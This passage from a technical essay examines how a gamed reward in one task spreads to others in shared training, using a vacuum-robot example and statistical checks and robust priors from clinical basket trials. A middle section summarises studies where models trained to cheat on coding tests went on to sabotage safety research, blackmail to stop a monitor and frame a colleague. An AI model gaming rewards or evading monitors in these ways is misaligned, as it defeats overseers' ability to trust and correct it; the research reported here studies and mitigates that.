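The vacuum could also fail this way. Suppose one neural network controls the robots in every home and learns the bag trick in the gamed home. The robot in the second home may then tip out its bag, even if that home's reward is accurate. Training there would discourage the trick, but a home with little data gets little training. Tasks with little data are therefore vulnerable to both kinds of spread, but the remedies differ. The table shows the effect each remedy should have, given how the two mechanisms work.

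| Remedy | The target's reward estimate is wrong | The target's reward is right, but a bad habit has spread |
|---|---|---|
| Share less between reward estimates | Reduces the error | Does nothing |
| Correct the source reward | Works after the system re-estimates the target's reward and retrains | Stops the habit growing but leaves it in the weights and saved outputs |
| Filter reused outputs | Does nothing unless those outputs also train the reward | Weakens the habit in later models |
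| Train longer on the target's reward | Makes the behaviour worse | Removes the habit if the reward penalises it |

The last row is the most dangerous to get wrong, because the same action fixes one problem and worsens the other. An engineer can tell the two problems apart by using the target's own reward to score target outputs with and without the habit. If the outputs with the habit score higher, the reward is at fault. OpenAI made this comparison for the Nerdy reward, which "stood out immediately", but doesn't give figures for the rewards used in ordinary conversation.

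Filtering has some experimental support. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) studies unwanted habits that language models pick up from patterns in their training data. In one case, a model rejected true statements after training on examples of rejecting false ones. Removing those examples reduced the problem, and so did adding examples of accepting true statements. The second option is useful when the model also learns something worth keeping from the original examples.

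A habit can also distort a reward model. OpenAI warns that developers may reuse model outputs as preference data. If the preferred answers happen to contain more goblins, a reward model trained on them may learn to favour goblins in every kind of task. OpenAI reports finding creature words in its fine-tuning data, but does not say whether they reached a reward model. If they did, that reward model could restore the habit even after OpenAI filtered the fine-tuning data.

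### Experiments with cheating at code

Several groups have tested more deliberately whether behaviour learned under a gamed reward spreads. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, on coding tasks it could pass by cheating. They then gave it new coding problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so an honest solution would fail. On short programming problems, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%.

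Cheating rose only slightly on repairs to larger pieces of software and on written tasks with an exploitable grading rule, such as a thank-you note scored by how often it expresses gratitude. The model had often cheated on the written tasks even before training, which left less room for an increase. Those tasks come from *School of Reward Hacks* by Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), who found that a model trained to cheat on harmless tasks can also misbehave in more serious ways.

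Khursheed and colleagues also tried to prevent cheating by first training the model to follow written rules, including one never to game an evaluation. The model still learned to cheat on the coding tasks, even when they kept rewarding it for following the rules during the coding training. It cheated less on the written tasks than the model without the initial rule training, so the rules had some effect on tasks unlike those with the gamed rewards, where the pressure to cheat was weaker.

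In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained models in coding environments with exploitable rewards. According to Jose and Stastny's summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

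Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, using a prompt that hinted at ways to pass without solving the problem. They then averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague for a financial violation. Misbehaviour rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. This makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning on code caused the rise by itself.

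Results were weaker in other models. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the Anthropic experiment with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In one version, the prompt described the exploits and told the models not to use them, but the models learned to use them under most training settings. In another, the models learned about the exploits only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, and two of the four then learned to cheat. The table shows how often they misbehaved afterwards, with two training runs for each model.

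| Model and run | Open-ended questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 10% | 39% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The overall rate depends heavily on one test, and two runs of the same model can differ a lot. Olmo 32B clearly misbehaved more than its comparison model, which was trained the same way but without exploitable rewards. The evidence for Olmo 7B is weaker, although its rates were higher, because its comparison model had also drifted towards misbehaviour. In a third version that combined the documents with the prompt, the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, misbehaved less after training than before.

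In an earlier OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment. But an internal feature that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" became more active, so the training may have changed the model in ways that the main measure missed.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that cheating spreads to similar tasks. Whether it also spreads to very different kinds of misbehaviour seems to depend on the model and the details of training, but nobody has yet worked out which details matter.

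### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

The best-known mitigation is *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer adds a line to the prompt during training that says cheating is acceptable in this setting. Jose and Stastny found that models trained this way still cheated on the coding problems, but otherwise misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to cheat. One explanation is that training then strengthens cheating as obedience to an instruction rather than as part of a wider pattern of bad conduct.

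This remedy is meant to limit the spread of behaviour learned from a gamed reward, but it leaves the reward itself in place. The evidence for it is mixed, as Golechha and colleagues measured no benefit in their models.

The goblin habit shows how such confinement can fail. The faulty reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit still spread. That prompt told the model to be playful but didn't mention creatures. Jose and Stastny cite earlier work in which how well inoculation worked depended on how specifically the prompt described the behaviour. A prompt that explicitly asked for goblins might have confined the habit to the Nerdy personality, but OpenAI would have had to know about the habit before writing one.

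Jose and Stastny also tested whether a developer could inoculate a model ahead of time. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in training environments. Afterwards the model spoke well of cheating, even under hostile questioning. But once it had learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined measure, while the five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Some of this difference predated the reinforcement learning, because the documents had already raised misbehaviour on the monitoring test.

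Documents could create a new association, however. After training on about 19,000 documents that described cheating models as consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, the model gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions once it had learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suspect that the first set of documents failed because it had to override an existing link between cheating and bad conduct. They tested only one model and one environment, and the documents contained far less text than the pretraining data. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a model's statements about a behaviour to predict how that behaviour will spread.

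A fix that passes its tests may still be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until a particular context triggers it. Similarly, a developer who retired the Nerdy personality and tested only ordinary prompts could miss mentions of goblins that appear when a user asks for a playful answer.

### Joint training with sound rewards

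The spread of one chatbot habit does not show that training one model on many tasks usually does harm. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in five domains, using rewards that a program could check. One version learned all five domains together. Five others each learned a single domain, and the researchers then combined them into one model. The table compares joint training with training in the relevant domain alone.

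| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Relevant domain alone | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 56.0 | 77.7 | 81.2 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench v5) | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.2 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 53.6 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 61.2 |
| Using tools (BFCL v3) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 |

Joint training slightly reduced performance in coding but improved it in mathematics, instruction following and tool use. It produced similar results to separate training followed by combination, using 58.3% of the computing time.

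But joint training badly damaged one skill that no reward covered, and the ordinary test scores did not show the loss. The researchers asked the models to reread their reasoning and judge whether their answers were correct. The average score fell from 83.3 before reinforcement learning to 58.1 after joint training, and the score on instruction-following tasks fell from 72.3 to 27.5. Averaging the weights of separately trained models preserved the skill almost completely, with an average score of 82.3.

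*To Mix or To Merge* says checkable rewards eliminate reward hacking, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* disagrees, because a program that checks only the final answer will also reward a lucky guess or made-up reasoning. The good results for joint training therefore apply to rewards that were at least mostly sound, and nobody deliberately corrupted one of the five to test the effect on the other four.

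Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, found more interference when they trained Qwen and Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics and general chat. When the Qwen model learned mathematics first, its later chat score was 38.3, 9.6 points lower than with chat training alone. Learning both together gave a chat score of 38.0. When it learned chat first, the loss in mathematics was only 1.3 points. The Llama model did worst when it learned mathematics second, which lowered its chat score to −0.1, compared with 31.0 when it learned chat second.

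Part of the disagreement may come from the rewards. Cai and colleagues scored chat with a learned reward model, whereas every reward in *To Mix or To Merge* followed explicit rules. The starting models also differed, since the 4-billion-parameter model had already trained on 14 million examples covering most of the same domains. Neither study tests these possible causes separately. Cai and colleagues are not alone in finding interference, as *One Step, One Lead* (2026) cites several other recent studies that report uneven transfer or losses in some domains. The damage may be easy to repair, however. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) reports that brief retraining in the affected domain restores performance, and that the conflict can occur in small parts of a network even when its overall updates look unrelated.

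Cai and colleagues reduce interference by editing the updates. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients for two tasks in one part of the network, and their inner product is negative, an improvement in one task tends to harm the other. The method then removes the conflicting part of each gradient:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\,g_2$$

and likewise for $g_2$. This raised the average score across all the tests from 40.4 to 44.9 for the Qwen model and from 25.9 to 30.2 for the Llama model.

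The method would probably not have stopped the goblin habit from spreading. It acts only when the gradients of two tasks conflict, and an ordinary chat reward that neither favours nor penalises creature words would not conflict with a Nerdy reward that favours them. If the ordinary reward did penalise goblins, the edit would protect it from the Nerdy reward but would also remove part of the update that discourages them. The method treats both gradients the same way, so it cannot identify which of two conflicting rewards is faulty.

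## Checks that reveal harmful sharing

Agreement between two tasks' gradients doesn't prove that sharing is safe. Statisticians have developed more direct checks on partial pooling. They didn't design these checks for gamed rewards, but the worked example with four homes shows what each one would catch.

### Gradient agreement as a warning sign

*One Step, One Lead* tested whether conflict between gradients predicts damage. In each of 32 runs, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model took one training step on mathematics and then one on chat. The damage was how much the chat step raised the model's loss on separate mathematics answers.

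Runs with more gradient conflict did not reliably suffer more damage, so conflict was not a good warning sign. The correlation between the two was −0.19 for the gradients as a whole and −0.22 when the researchers measured conflict separately in different parts of the network. Both uncertainty intervals included zero. A measure of how far the chat step reversed the effects of the mathematics step did better, with a correlation of 0.40 and an interval from 0.05 to 0.69. But that measure requires both steps to have happened already, so it can only diagnose damage afterward.

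This is a single preprint on one small model, and the gradients covered only 2.5% of its parameters. Its main text reports agreeing gradients in nine of 16 runs, but its appendix describes 32 runs. Still, version (c) of the vacuum example, where all three sources are gamed in the same way, gives a reason to expect agreement to mislead. If training starts from a weight of 0, all four homes' gradients push the weight up. The target home's gradient changes direction only when the weight passes 1, and the three sources together have 300 times as much influence as the target.

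### Pooled and unpooled estimates on held-out data

The most direct check is whether pooling improves predictions of held-out target data. An engineer can set aside one of the target home's five demonstrations, fit the model to the other four with and without the source homes' data, and compare how well the two fits predict the fifth. Repeating this for each demonstration gives an average error for each method.

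Five demonstrations are too few for a reliable held-out comparison. If the target's observed value is the average of five equally noisy readings, each reading has a variance of 5. In version (a), where one of the three sources is gamed, the expected squared error on a held-out reading is 6.3 without pooling and 6.7 with it. Noise in the reading accounts for 5 of each figure. The comparison would favour the unpooled estimate only about half the time, which is no better than chance.

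The check works much better in version (c), where the pooled error is 13.9 and the comparison would favour the unpooled estimate about 92% of the time. If the readings were twice as noisy, this rate would fall to about 54%. The check can also reject useful sharing. With three honest sources and the between-task variance fixed as in version (a), it would favour the unpooled estimate about 17% of the time.

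More demonstrations help only if they provide information about the error, and demonstrations with an ordinary vacuum may not. The engineer also needs to check the target's error separately, because an average over all four homes could hide the harm, as the total error did in version (a).

### How much of an estimate comes from other tasks

An engineer can also measure how heavily a task relies on the others. *Bayesian Measures of Explained Variance and Pooling in Multilevel (Hierarchical) Models* (Gelman and Pardoe, 2006) calls this the *pooling factor*. For a single task in the simplest model, it equals the shrinkage strength $B$ in the worked example.

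They also define a pooling factor for a whole group of tasks. If $\epsilon_k$ is the gap between task $k$'s true value and the value the model predicts from what the tasks share, then

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{\text{variance across tasks of the estimated } \epsilon_k}{\text{average variance across tasks of the possible } \epsilon_k}$$

$\lambda$ compares how much the estimates vary across tasks with how much random draws from the model's posterior distribution vary. If the estimates vary much less than the draws, the model has pulled the estimates together and $\lambda$ is close to 1. Gelman and Pardoe suggest 0.5 as a reference point, above which the estimates rely more on the group than on each task's own data. Calculating $\lambda$ requires only one fitted model.

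A simple model of county averages, fitted to radon measurements from 919 houses in 85 Minnesota counties, had a pooling factor of 0.54. Adding soil uranium as a predictor and allowing for basements raised the factor to 0.78. A better model can therefore pool more, so a high factor is not evidence of harm.

The vacuum example shows how misleading the group figure can be. With three honest sources and the between-task standard deviation fixed at 0.5, $\lambda$ is 0.92. Replacing one honest source with the gamed home of version (a) lowers $\lambda$ to 0.01, because the gamed home makes the four estimates vary so much. The target's own pooling factor is 0.8 in both cases, so an engineer who took the drop in $\lambda$ to mean that the system had almost stopped sharing would be wrong.

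Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2019), in *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?*, propose another summary, the *partial pooling index*:

$$\text{PPI} = \frac{p_{\text{none}} - p_{\text{partial}}}{p_{\text{none}} - p_{\text{complete}}}$$

Each $p$ is an effective number of parameters, which is roughly how many separate quantities a model estimates from the data. The index requires three fits, with no pooling, partial pooling and complete pooling. In version (a), adding the weight that each home's estimate gives to that home's own data gives $p$. The three values are 4, 3.17 and 1, so the index is 0.28. The index also understates the target's dependence, because the three data-rich sources dominate the sum.

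Ogle and colleagues tested their index on 201,600 simulated datasets. As pooling grew stronger, the models produced fewer false differences between groups but missed more real ones. Strong pooling can therefore hide that a data-poor task differs from the others.

The more useful figure is the weight of each source in the target's estimate. In version (a), the target's data and the three sources each have a weight of about 25%. In version (c), the target's data have a weight of 0.3% and each source has 33%. These weights show where an error would do the most damage, but not whether there is an error. They are also harder to calculate for a neural reward model. Breheny notes in his lecture slides on Bayesian modelling that pooling factors don't extend easily beyond linear models with normal distributions.

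### Refitting with one source left out

Another way to measure a source's influence is to remove it and refit the model. This works for any model, although refitting a large reward model once per source could take a lot of compute. The table shows the target's estimate after each refit. In version (c), each refit also re-estimates the between-task variance.

| Source left out | Version (a) | Version (c) |
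|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| First (0.9 or 3.9) | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Second (1.0 or 4.0) | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Third (6.0 or 4.1) | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| All three | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In version (a), removing the gamed home brings the estimate back to about 1, and the robot cleans once instead of twice. But removing either of the other homes also changes the estimate noticeably. The refits show that the gamed home disagrees with the others, but they don't show that it is wrong. If two of the three homes were gamed in the same way, the ungamed one would look like the outlier.

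In version (c), removing any one source changes almost nothing, because the other two contain the same error. This stability might reassure an engineer. Removing all three exposes the problem, but testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 20 sources have more than a million subsets. A better approach is to remove sources that might share a fault together, such as all the homes with the same model of robot or all the rewards from one designer. This requires information about where the data came from, which the fitted model doesn't provide.

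### Testing for conflict between prior and data

If the target task's data would be very unlikely under the prior learned from the source tasks, the prior may be wrong for that task. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, divided a Bayesian model into a predictive part for criticising it and a posterior part for estimation. His check calculates the probability, before any data are seen, of getting data at least as unlikely as those observed. A guide from the US Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT) discusses the method because a strong enough prior can guarantee that a new system is accepted.

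In *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, Evans and Moshonov (2006) point out that Box's check does not distinguish between a prior that puts most of its weight on the wrong values and a model that is wrong about how the data arise. To isolate the problem with the prior, they use only the summary of the data that is relevant to the unknown value. In the vacuum example, that summary is the target's observed value $y$.

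If the shared mean $m$ is known, the prior predicts that $y$ will be normally distributed around $m$ with variance $s^2+\tau^2$, where $s$ is the standard error and $\tau^2$ is the between-task variance. When the mean is an estimate with variance $v$, this adds to the uncertainty, and the standardised gap is

$$z = \frac{|y-m|}{\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2+v}}$$

If the model is right, $z$ exceeds 1.96 only 5% of the time. The same formula can test one source against the others. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* covers the more general case where data sources, priors and model assumptions may all conflict.

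The table gives both tests for the worked example. The mean always excludes the tested home. Version (b) uses the same sources as version (a) but estimates the between-task variance from all three.

| Version | Target against the sources | Most extreme source against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| (a) One gamed source, $\tau$ fixed at 0.5 | 1.4 | 8.1 |
| (b) One gamed source, $\tau$ estimated | 0.5 | 1.4 |
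| (c) Three gamed sources, target standard error of 1 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| (c) Three gamed sources, target standard error of 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

In version (a), the target's data are too noisy to show a conflict, but the gamed source clearly differs from the other two. In version (c), the sources pass because they agree, and only the target's data can reveal the error. The data reveal it if the target's standard error is 1, but not if it is 2, as it would be with a quarter as much data. Over many possible sets of demonstrations, the chance of a gap above 1.96 would fall from 85% to 32% with the larger standard error.

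A larger standard error makes the shrinkage stronger and the standardised gap smaller, so an error in the shared prior is hardest to detect from the tasks that depend on it most.

The usual threshold is also too high to catch mild harm. With a fixed shared mean, pooling starts to hurt at $(m-w)^2 = s^2+2\tau^2$. If the target's observed value happens to equal its true weight, the standardised gap at that point is

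$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2+2\tau^2}{s^2+\tau^2}} = \sqrt{2-B}$$

This is never more than 1.41, and it is 1.10 in the target home when $\tau = 0.5$. Pooling in version (a) is harmful at a gap of 1.4, well below 1.96. Lowering the threshold to 1.10 would flag that case, but also about 27% of tasks where the model is right.

Version (b) passes both tests because the gamed source has made the estimated between-task variance large. When the variance is estimated this way from $n$ sources, the gap for a single outlier cannot exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$, however extreme the outlier is. With three sources, the limit is about 1.41. Evans and Moshonov describe a related effect in a model where the variance of the prior is unknown. Their test can never give evidence against the normal shape of the prior, because some choice of variance would always avoid the conflict. An engineer can avoid the limit on the gap by estimating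 the between-task variance without the source being tested. In version (b), the other two sources then give an estimate of zero, and the gap rises to about 41. However, an estimate of zero from only two sources is unreliable.

In the vemurafenib trial, for example, none of the ten colorectal patients who took the drug alone responded, compared with 17 of the 48 patients (35%) in the other four groups that took it alone. If the colorectal patients had the same true response rate as the others, the probability of seeing no responses would be about 1.3%. If rates differ between cancers with a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale, the probability rises to about 7%. The result looks surprising only under a prior that assumes the cancers are very similar.

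A conflict doesn't always matter in practice. Evans and Moshonov suggest comparing the conclusions with those from a prior that carries little information, and ignoring the conflict if the difference is too small to matter. In version (a), the robot cleans twice with the pooled estimate of 2.2 but once with the unpooled estimate of 1.0, so the difference matters. If the gamed value had been 4 instead of 6, the pooled estimate would have been 1.7 and the robot would still have cleaned once.

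The test also assumes that the model correctly describes how the data arise, which is false for a gamed source. Evans and Moshonov recommend checking this assumption before testing the prior, and say that more data can't fix it if it is wrong. But the gamed home's logs would probably pass an ordinary check because they are consistent with one another. Testing the assumption properly requires evidence from outside the logs.

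### Comparing what two rewards make an agent do

An engineer should also compare the behaviour that the pooled reward, the unpooled reward and each refit produce in the same situations, because differences in weights are a poor guide to differences in behaviour.

Running a full planner or training a new agent for every reward can be slow, so researchers have also developed distances that compare rewards directly. One is EPIC, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first removes a kind of difference that can't affect which behaviour is best, such as a bonus for reaching a place that the agent loses again on leaving. It then measures the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a chosen set of situations and actions:

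$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale or in ways that EPIC removes, and 1 for exact opposites.

In the vacuum example, the engineer can treat each of the three passes as a separate choice between cleaning and stopping, and count only the immediate reward. The distance between a weight of 1 and a weight of 4 is then 0.40. But if the engineer includes only the first pass, the distance is zero, because both rewards favour cleaning. The comparison has to include situations where the error would show, and an engineer who doesn't suspect a problem may leave them out.

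The robot's behaviour can also change a lot when the distance barely changes. A weight of 1.9 is 0.29 from the true reward and a weight of 2.1 is 0.31 from it, but with a weight of 2.1 the robot cleans twice and earns half as much true reward. Because the true reward is unknown in practice, an engineer can only measure distances between estimates. In version (c), the refits that leave out one source would all be close together and would all make the robot clean three times.

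### Evidence that the gamed reward did not produce

Held-out logs can expose a reward that has overfitted its training data, but not one that is gamed, because they contain the same bag trick as the training logs.

Scoring the robot's behaviour in new rooms with the learned reward is no better. In version (c), cleaning three times scores about 12 more than cleaning once under the learned weight of 3.99, so an engineer who relied on that score would see a clear improvement, even though cleaning three times scores 12 less under the true weight.

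A useful check needs a measurement that the robot's behaviour can't inflate in the same way. Someone could inspect the floor, weigh the dust that leaves the house, or ask the household whether the noise was worth it. The inspections should start with the sources with the most weight in the target's estimate. In version (c), finding the bag trick in one home would cast doubt on all three if they have the same model of robot.

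Inspecting a sample of nights can be enough. If the robot empties its bag on one night in ten, 29 randomly chosen visits give a 95% chance of seeing the result at least once. Choosing the nights with the highest dust totals should require fewer visits, because the trick inflates those totals. Some random visits are still worthwhile, since other exploits might not produce unusual scores.

People can also miss reward gaming. An automated reviewer may share the reward's errors if it learned from the same data, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a second evaluator to their ensemble experiments.

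## Priors that limit how far one task can mislead another

Nobody can inspect every floor, so some gamed rewards will enter a shared prior unnoticed. Statisticians have designed priors, mostly for clinical trials, that limit this kind of damage in advance. Some protect the shared mean from one bad source, while others protect a target that is unlike its sources. The example with four homes shows how much the choice between them matters.

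### A cap on how far an estimate can move

Efron and Morris proposed the simplest remedy in *Limiting the Risk of Bayes and Empirical Bayes Estimators*, a pair of papers from 1971 and 1972. Their *limited-translation* estimator shrinks each estimate toward the shared mean but never moves it more than a set distance from the task's own data. In its simplest form,

$$\hat{w}_D = y + \max\left(-Ds,\ \min\left(Ds,\ B(m-y)\right)\right)$$

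The engineer chooses $D$, the farthest that shrinkage may move the estimate from the task's observed value $y$ toward the shared mean $m$, measured in standard errors $s$. If $m$ is fixed, the mean squared error is at most $(1+D^2)s^2$, however wrong $m$ is. With $D=1$, this limit is twice the mean squared error of using the task's own data alone.

In version (c), where three gamed homes all give a weight of about 4, a cap of one standard error lowers the target's estimate from 4.0 to 2.0. But the cap is looser when the target home has less data. With a quarter as many demonstrations, its standard error would be 2 and the cap would allow an estimate of 3.0.

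A tighter cap loses more of the benefit of sharing. With three honest sources, the target's mean squared error is 0.06 under ordinary pooling, 0.17 with $D=1$ and 0.42 with $D=0.5$, compared with 1.0 without pooling. An absurd source also still pulls on the target's estimate under the cap. Gamed homes with a weight of 40 would move the estimate as far as gamed homes with a weight of 4.

### Heavy tails across the sources

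Under a normal prior, a source pulls harder on the shared mean the further away it is. A prior with heavier tails, such as Student's $t$, treats a very distant value as an oddity that says little about the other tasks. To find the most probable shared mean, one can multiply each task's usual weight by approximately

$$\frac{\nu+1}{\nu+z^2}, \qquad z = \frac{y-m}{\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}}$$

and recompute the mean until it settles. The number $\nu$, called the degrees of freedom, controls the tails, and smaller values make them heavier. As $z$ grows, the multiplier falls faster than the distance rises, so the source's pull eventually fades to almost nothing.

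In version (a), where one of the three source homes is gamed, setting $\nu$ to 4 makes that home count about 1/24 as much as each of the other two. The target's estimate drops from 2.2 to 1.04, compared with 0.96 if the gamed home had no influence. The other two homes can still help the target, which they could barely do in version (b).

A heavy-tailed prior discounts outliers, so it favours the majority of sources even when they are misspecified. If the sources were 1.0, 6.0 and 6.1, the honest home would be the outlier, and discounting it would raise the target's estimate from 3.5 to more than 4.5. Heavy tails make no difference in version (c), because no source is an outlier and the estimated between-task variance is zero, which leaves the prior with no spread.

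### An escape route for the target

Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2016), in *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata*, let each task leave the shared prior. In their *exchangeable–nonexchangeable* model,

$$w_k \sim \begin{cases} N(m,\tau^2) & \text{with probability } \pi_k \\ N(m_k,v_k) & \text{with probability } 1-\pi_k \end{cases}$$

Tasks in the top line share a mean and variance. A task in the bottom line has its own prior, usually a vague one, and borrows no information from other tasks. Investigators often set $\pi_k$ to 0.5 because they have little idea which tasks belong together.

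In *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information*, Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014) apply a similar idea to a new trial. They use earlier trials to predict how the new trial's control patients will fare, then mix that prediction with a vague prior. The vague prior allows only the new trial to depart from the common distribution that the earlier trials share.

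In both models, the data decide how much weight each component gets. If $f_{\text{shared}}(y)$ and $f_{\text{own}}(y)$ are the probability densities that the two components gave to the target's observed value in advance, then

$$P(\text{shared} \mid y) = \frac{\pi f_{\text{shared}}(y)}{\pi f_{\text{shared}}(y) + (1-\pi) f_{\text{own}}(y)}$$

Suppose the engineer in version (c) gives the target an even mixture of the shared prior and an independent $N(0,10^2)$ prior. The target's observed value is 1.0, with a standard error of 1. The shared prior, centred on 4.0, gave this value a density of 0.0045, while the independent prior gave it 0.0395. The probability of the shared component therefore falls from 50% to 10%, and the estimate is

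$$0.10 \times 3.99 + 0.90 \times 0.99 \approx 1.3$$

The robot then cleans once, as it should. But if the target's standard error is 2, the densities are 0.065 and 0.039, so the probability of the shared component rises to 62% and the estimate is 2.9. Like a conflict test, the mixture works only if the target data reveal the conflict.

A less extreme error can be worse for the target. If all three gamed homes had a weight of about 2.5 instead of 4, the target's observed value would no longer seem surprising. With a standard error of 1, the mixture would give an estimate of 2.1, which is high enough to cause an unnecessary second pass.

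Making the independent prior vaguer does not make the mixture safer, because a wider prior spreads its probability over more values and gives less to the one observed. With $N(0,100^2)$ in place of $N(0,10^2)$, the estimate in version (c) doubles from 1.3 to 2.6. For trials, Neuenschwander and colleagues suggest guessing a plausible response rate $\rho$ and setting the prior's variance on the log-odds scale to $1/\rho + 1/(1-\rho)$, as Daniells and colleagues explain in their work on adding patient groups. The resulting prior is about as informative as a single patient.

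Real data may not settle whether a group belongs with the others. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, reanalysed the vemurafenib trial with five existing methods and their own modified mixture. Under the ordinary mixture, the probability that the colorectal patients belonged with the other groups started at 50% and stayed there. The ordinary mixture still estimated their response rate at 5.9%, which was closer to the roughly 4% seen in later studies than the plain hierarchical model's 9.7%.

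### Discounting the source data

A *power prior* reduces the influence of source data by raising their likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. Ibrahim and Chen introduced it in 2000 for using past studies in a new one. If $L(w \mid D_0)$ is the likelihood of the source data and $p_0(w)$ is the prior before seeing them, the new prior is

$$p(w \mid D_0) \propto L(w \mid D_0)^{a}\,p_0(w)$$

The sources have no influence when $a=0$ and count in full when $a=1$. In the vacuum example, a power of 0.01 makes a source with a standard error of 0.1 count like one with a standard error of 1. The method assumes that source and target have the same true value, so a low power hedges against that assumption being false.

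Schmitt and Baumann (2024), in *Systematic comparison of Bayesian basket trial designs with unequal sample sizes*, adapt a version by Ollier, Morita and colleagues in which the power depends on the data. For a target group $k$ and source group $i$ with $n_k$ and $n_i$ patients, it is

$$a_{k,i} = \min\left(1, \frac{n_k}{n_i}\right)(1-H_{k,i})$$

The first factor stops a large source from contributing more information than the target's own data. $H_{k,i}$ is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two probability distributions match and approaches 1 as their overlap disappears. The method discounts the larger dataset to the size of the smaller one before measuring this distance.

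That step matters because a difference in sample size can look like a difference between tasks. Suppose two homes both have an observed weight of 1, with standard errors of 1 and 0.1. The Hellinger distance between the two normal distributions is 0.74, even though the observed weights are identical. Jin, Riviere and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials*, use distances between groups' results to set the correlations in a shared prior, so that similar groups share more information. Without an adjustment for sample size, such a rule may keep a task with little data from borrowing the information it needs.

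The table applies the remedies to the vacuum example, assuming the target's observed value is 1.0 and treating the ratio of precisions as the ratio of sample sizes.

| Method | (a) One gamed source | (c) Three gamed sources | (c) with a target standard error of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooling | 2.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Limited translation, $D=1$ | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Heavy tails across the sources | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
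| Even mixture on the target | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Adaptive power prior | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The mixture does little in version (a) because the target's data hardly conflict with the shared mean, even though one gamed home has distorted it. The engineer needs protection among the sources in version (a) and around the target in version (c), so using heavy tails and a mixture together would cover both.

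The adaptive power prior compares each source with the target separately, so it works in both places. However, it caps each source's contribution but not the total. If 20 homes shared the exploit instead of three, the estimate in version (c) would rise from 2.0 to 3.3. The mixture's estimate would stay at about 1.3, because the shared prior was already concentrated almost at a single point.

### Error rates and power in simulated trials

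Daniells and colleagues tested their methods on simulated trials modelled on the vemurafenib study. The simulated response rate was 15% in groups where the drug didn't work and 45% in groups where it did. One set of simulations had 13 patients in each of the five groups, and another used the real trial's group sizes of 20, 10, 8, 18 and 7. The success thresholds gave a false positive rate of about 10% when every group had 13 patients and the drug worked in none of them.

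The table shows results for the fifth group, which had 13 patients in one set and seven in the other. False positives are from trials where the drug worked in the other four groups but not in this one. Power is from trials where it worked in all five. "Model averaging" averages over every way of dividing the groups into subsets with equal response rates, weighting each division by how well it fits.

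| Method | False positives, 13 patients | Power, 13 patients | False positives, 7 patients | Power, 7 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate analysis | 10% | 88% | 8% | 68% |
| Hierarchical model | 42% | 98% | 51% | 95% |
| Chu and Yuan's calibrated model | 17% | 91% | 24% | 81% |
| Model averaging | 24% | 96% | 28% | 90% |
| Exchangeable–nonexchangeable | 16% | 92% | 28% | 88% |
| Modified version, cut-off 1/13 | 15% | 92% | 18% | 78% |
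| Modified version, cut-off 0 | 11% | 90% | 7% | 69% |

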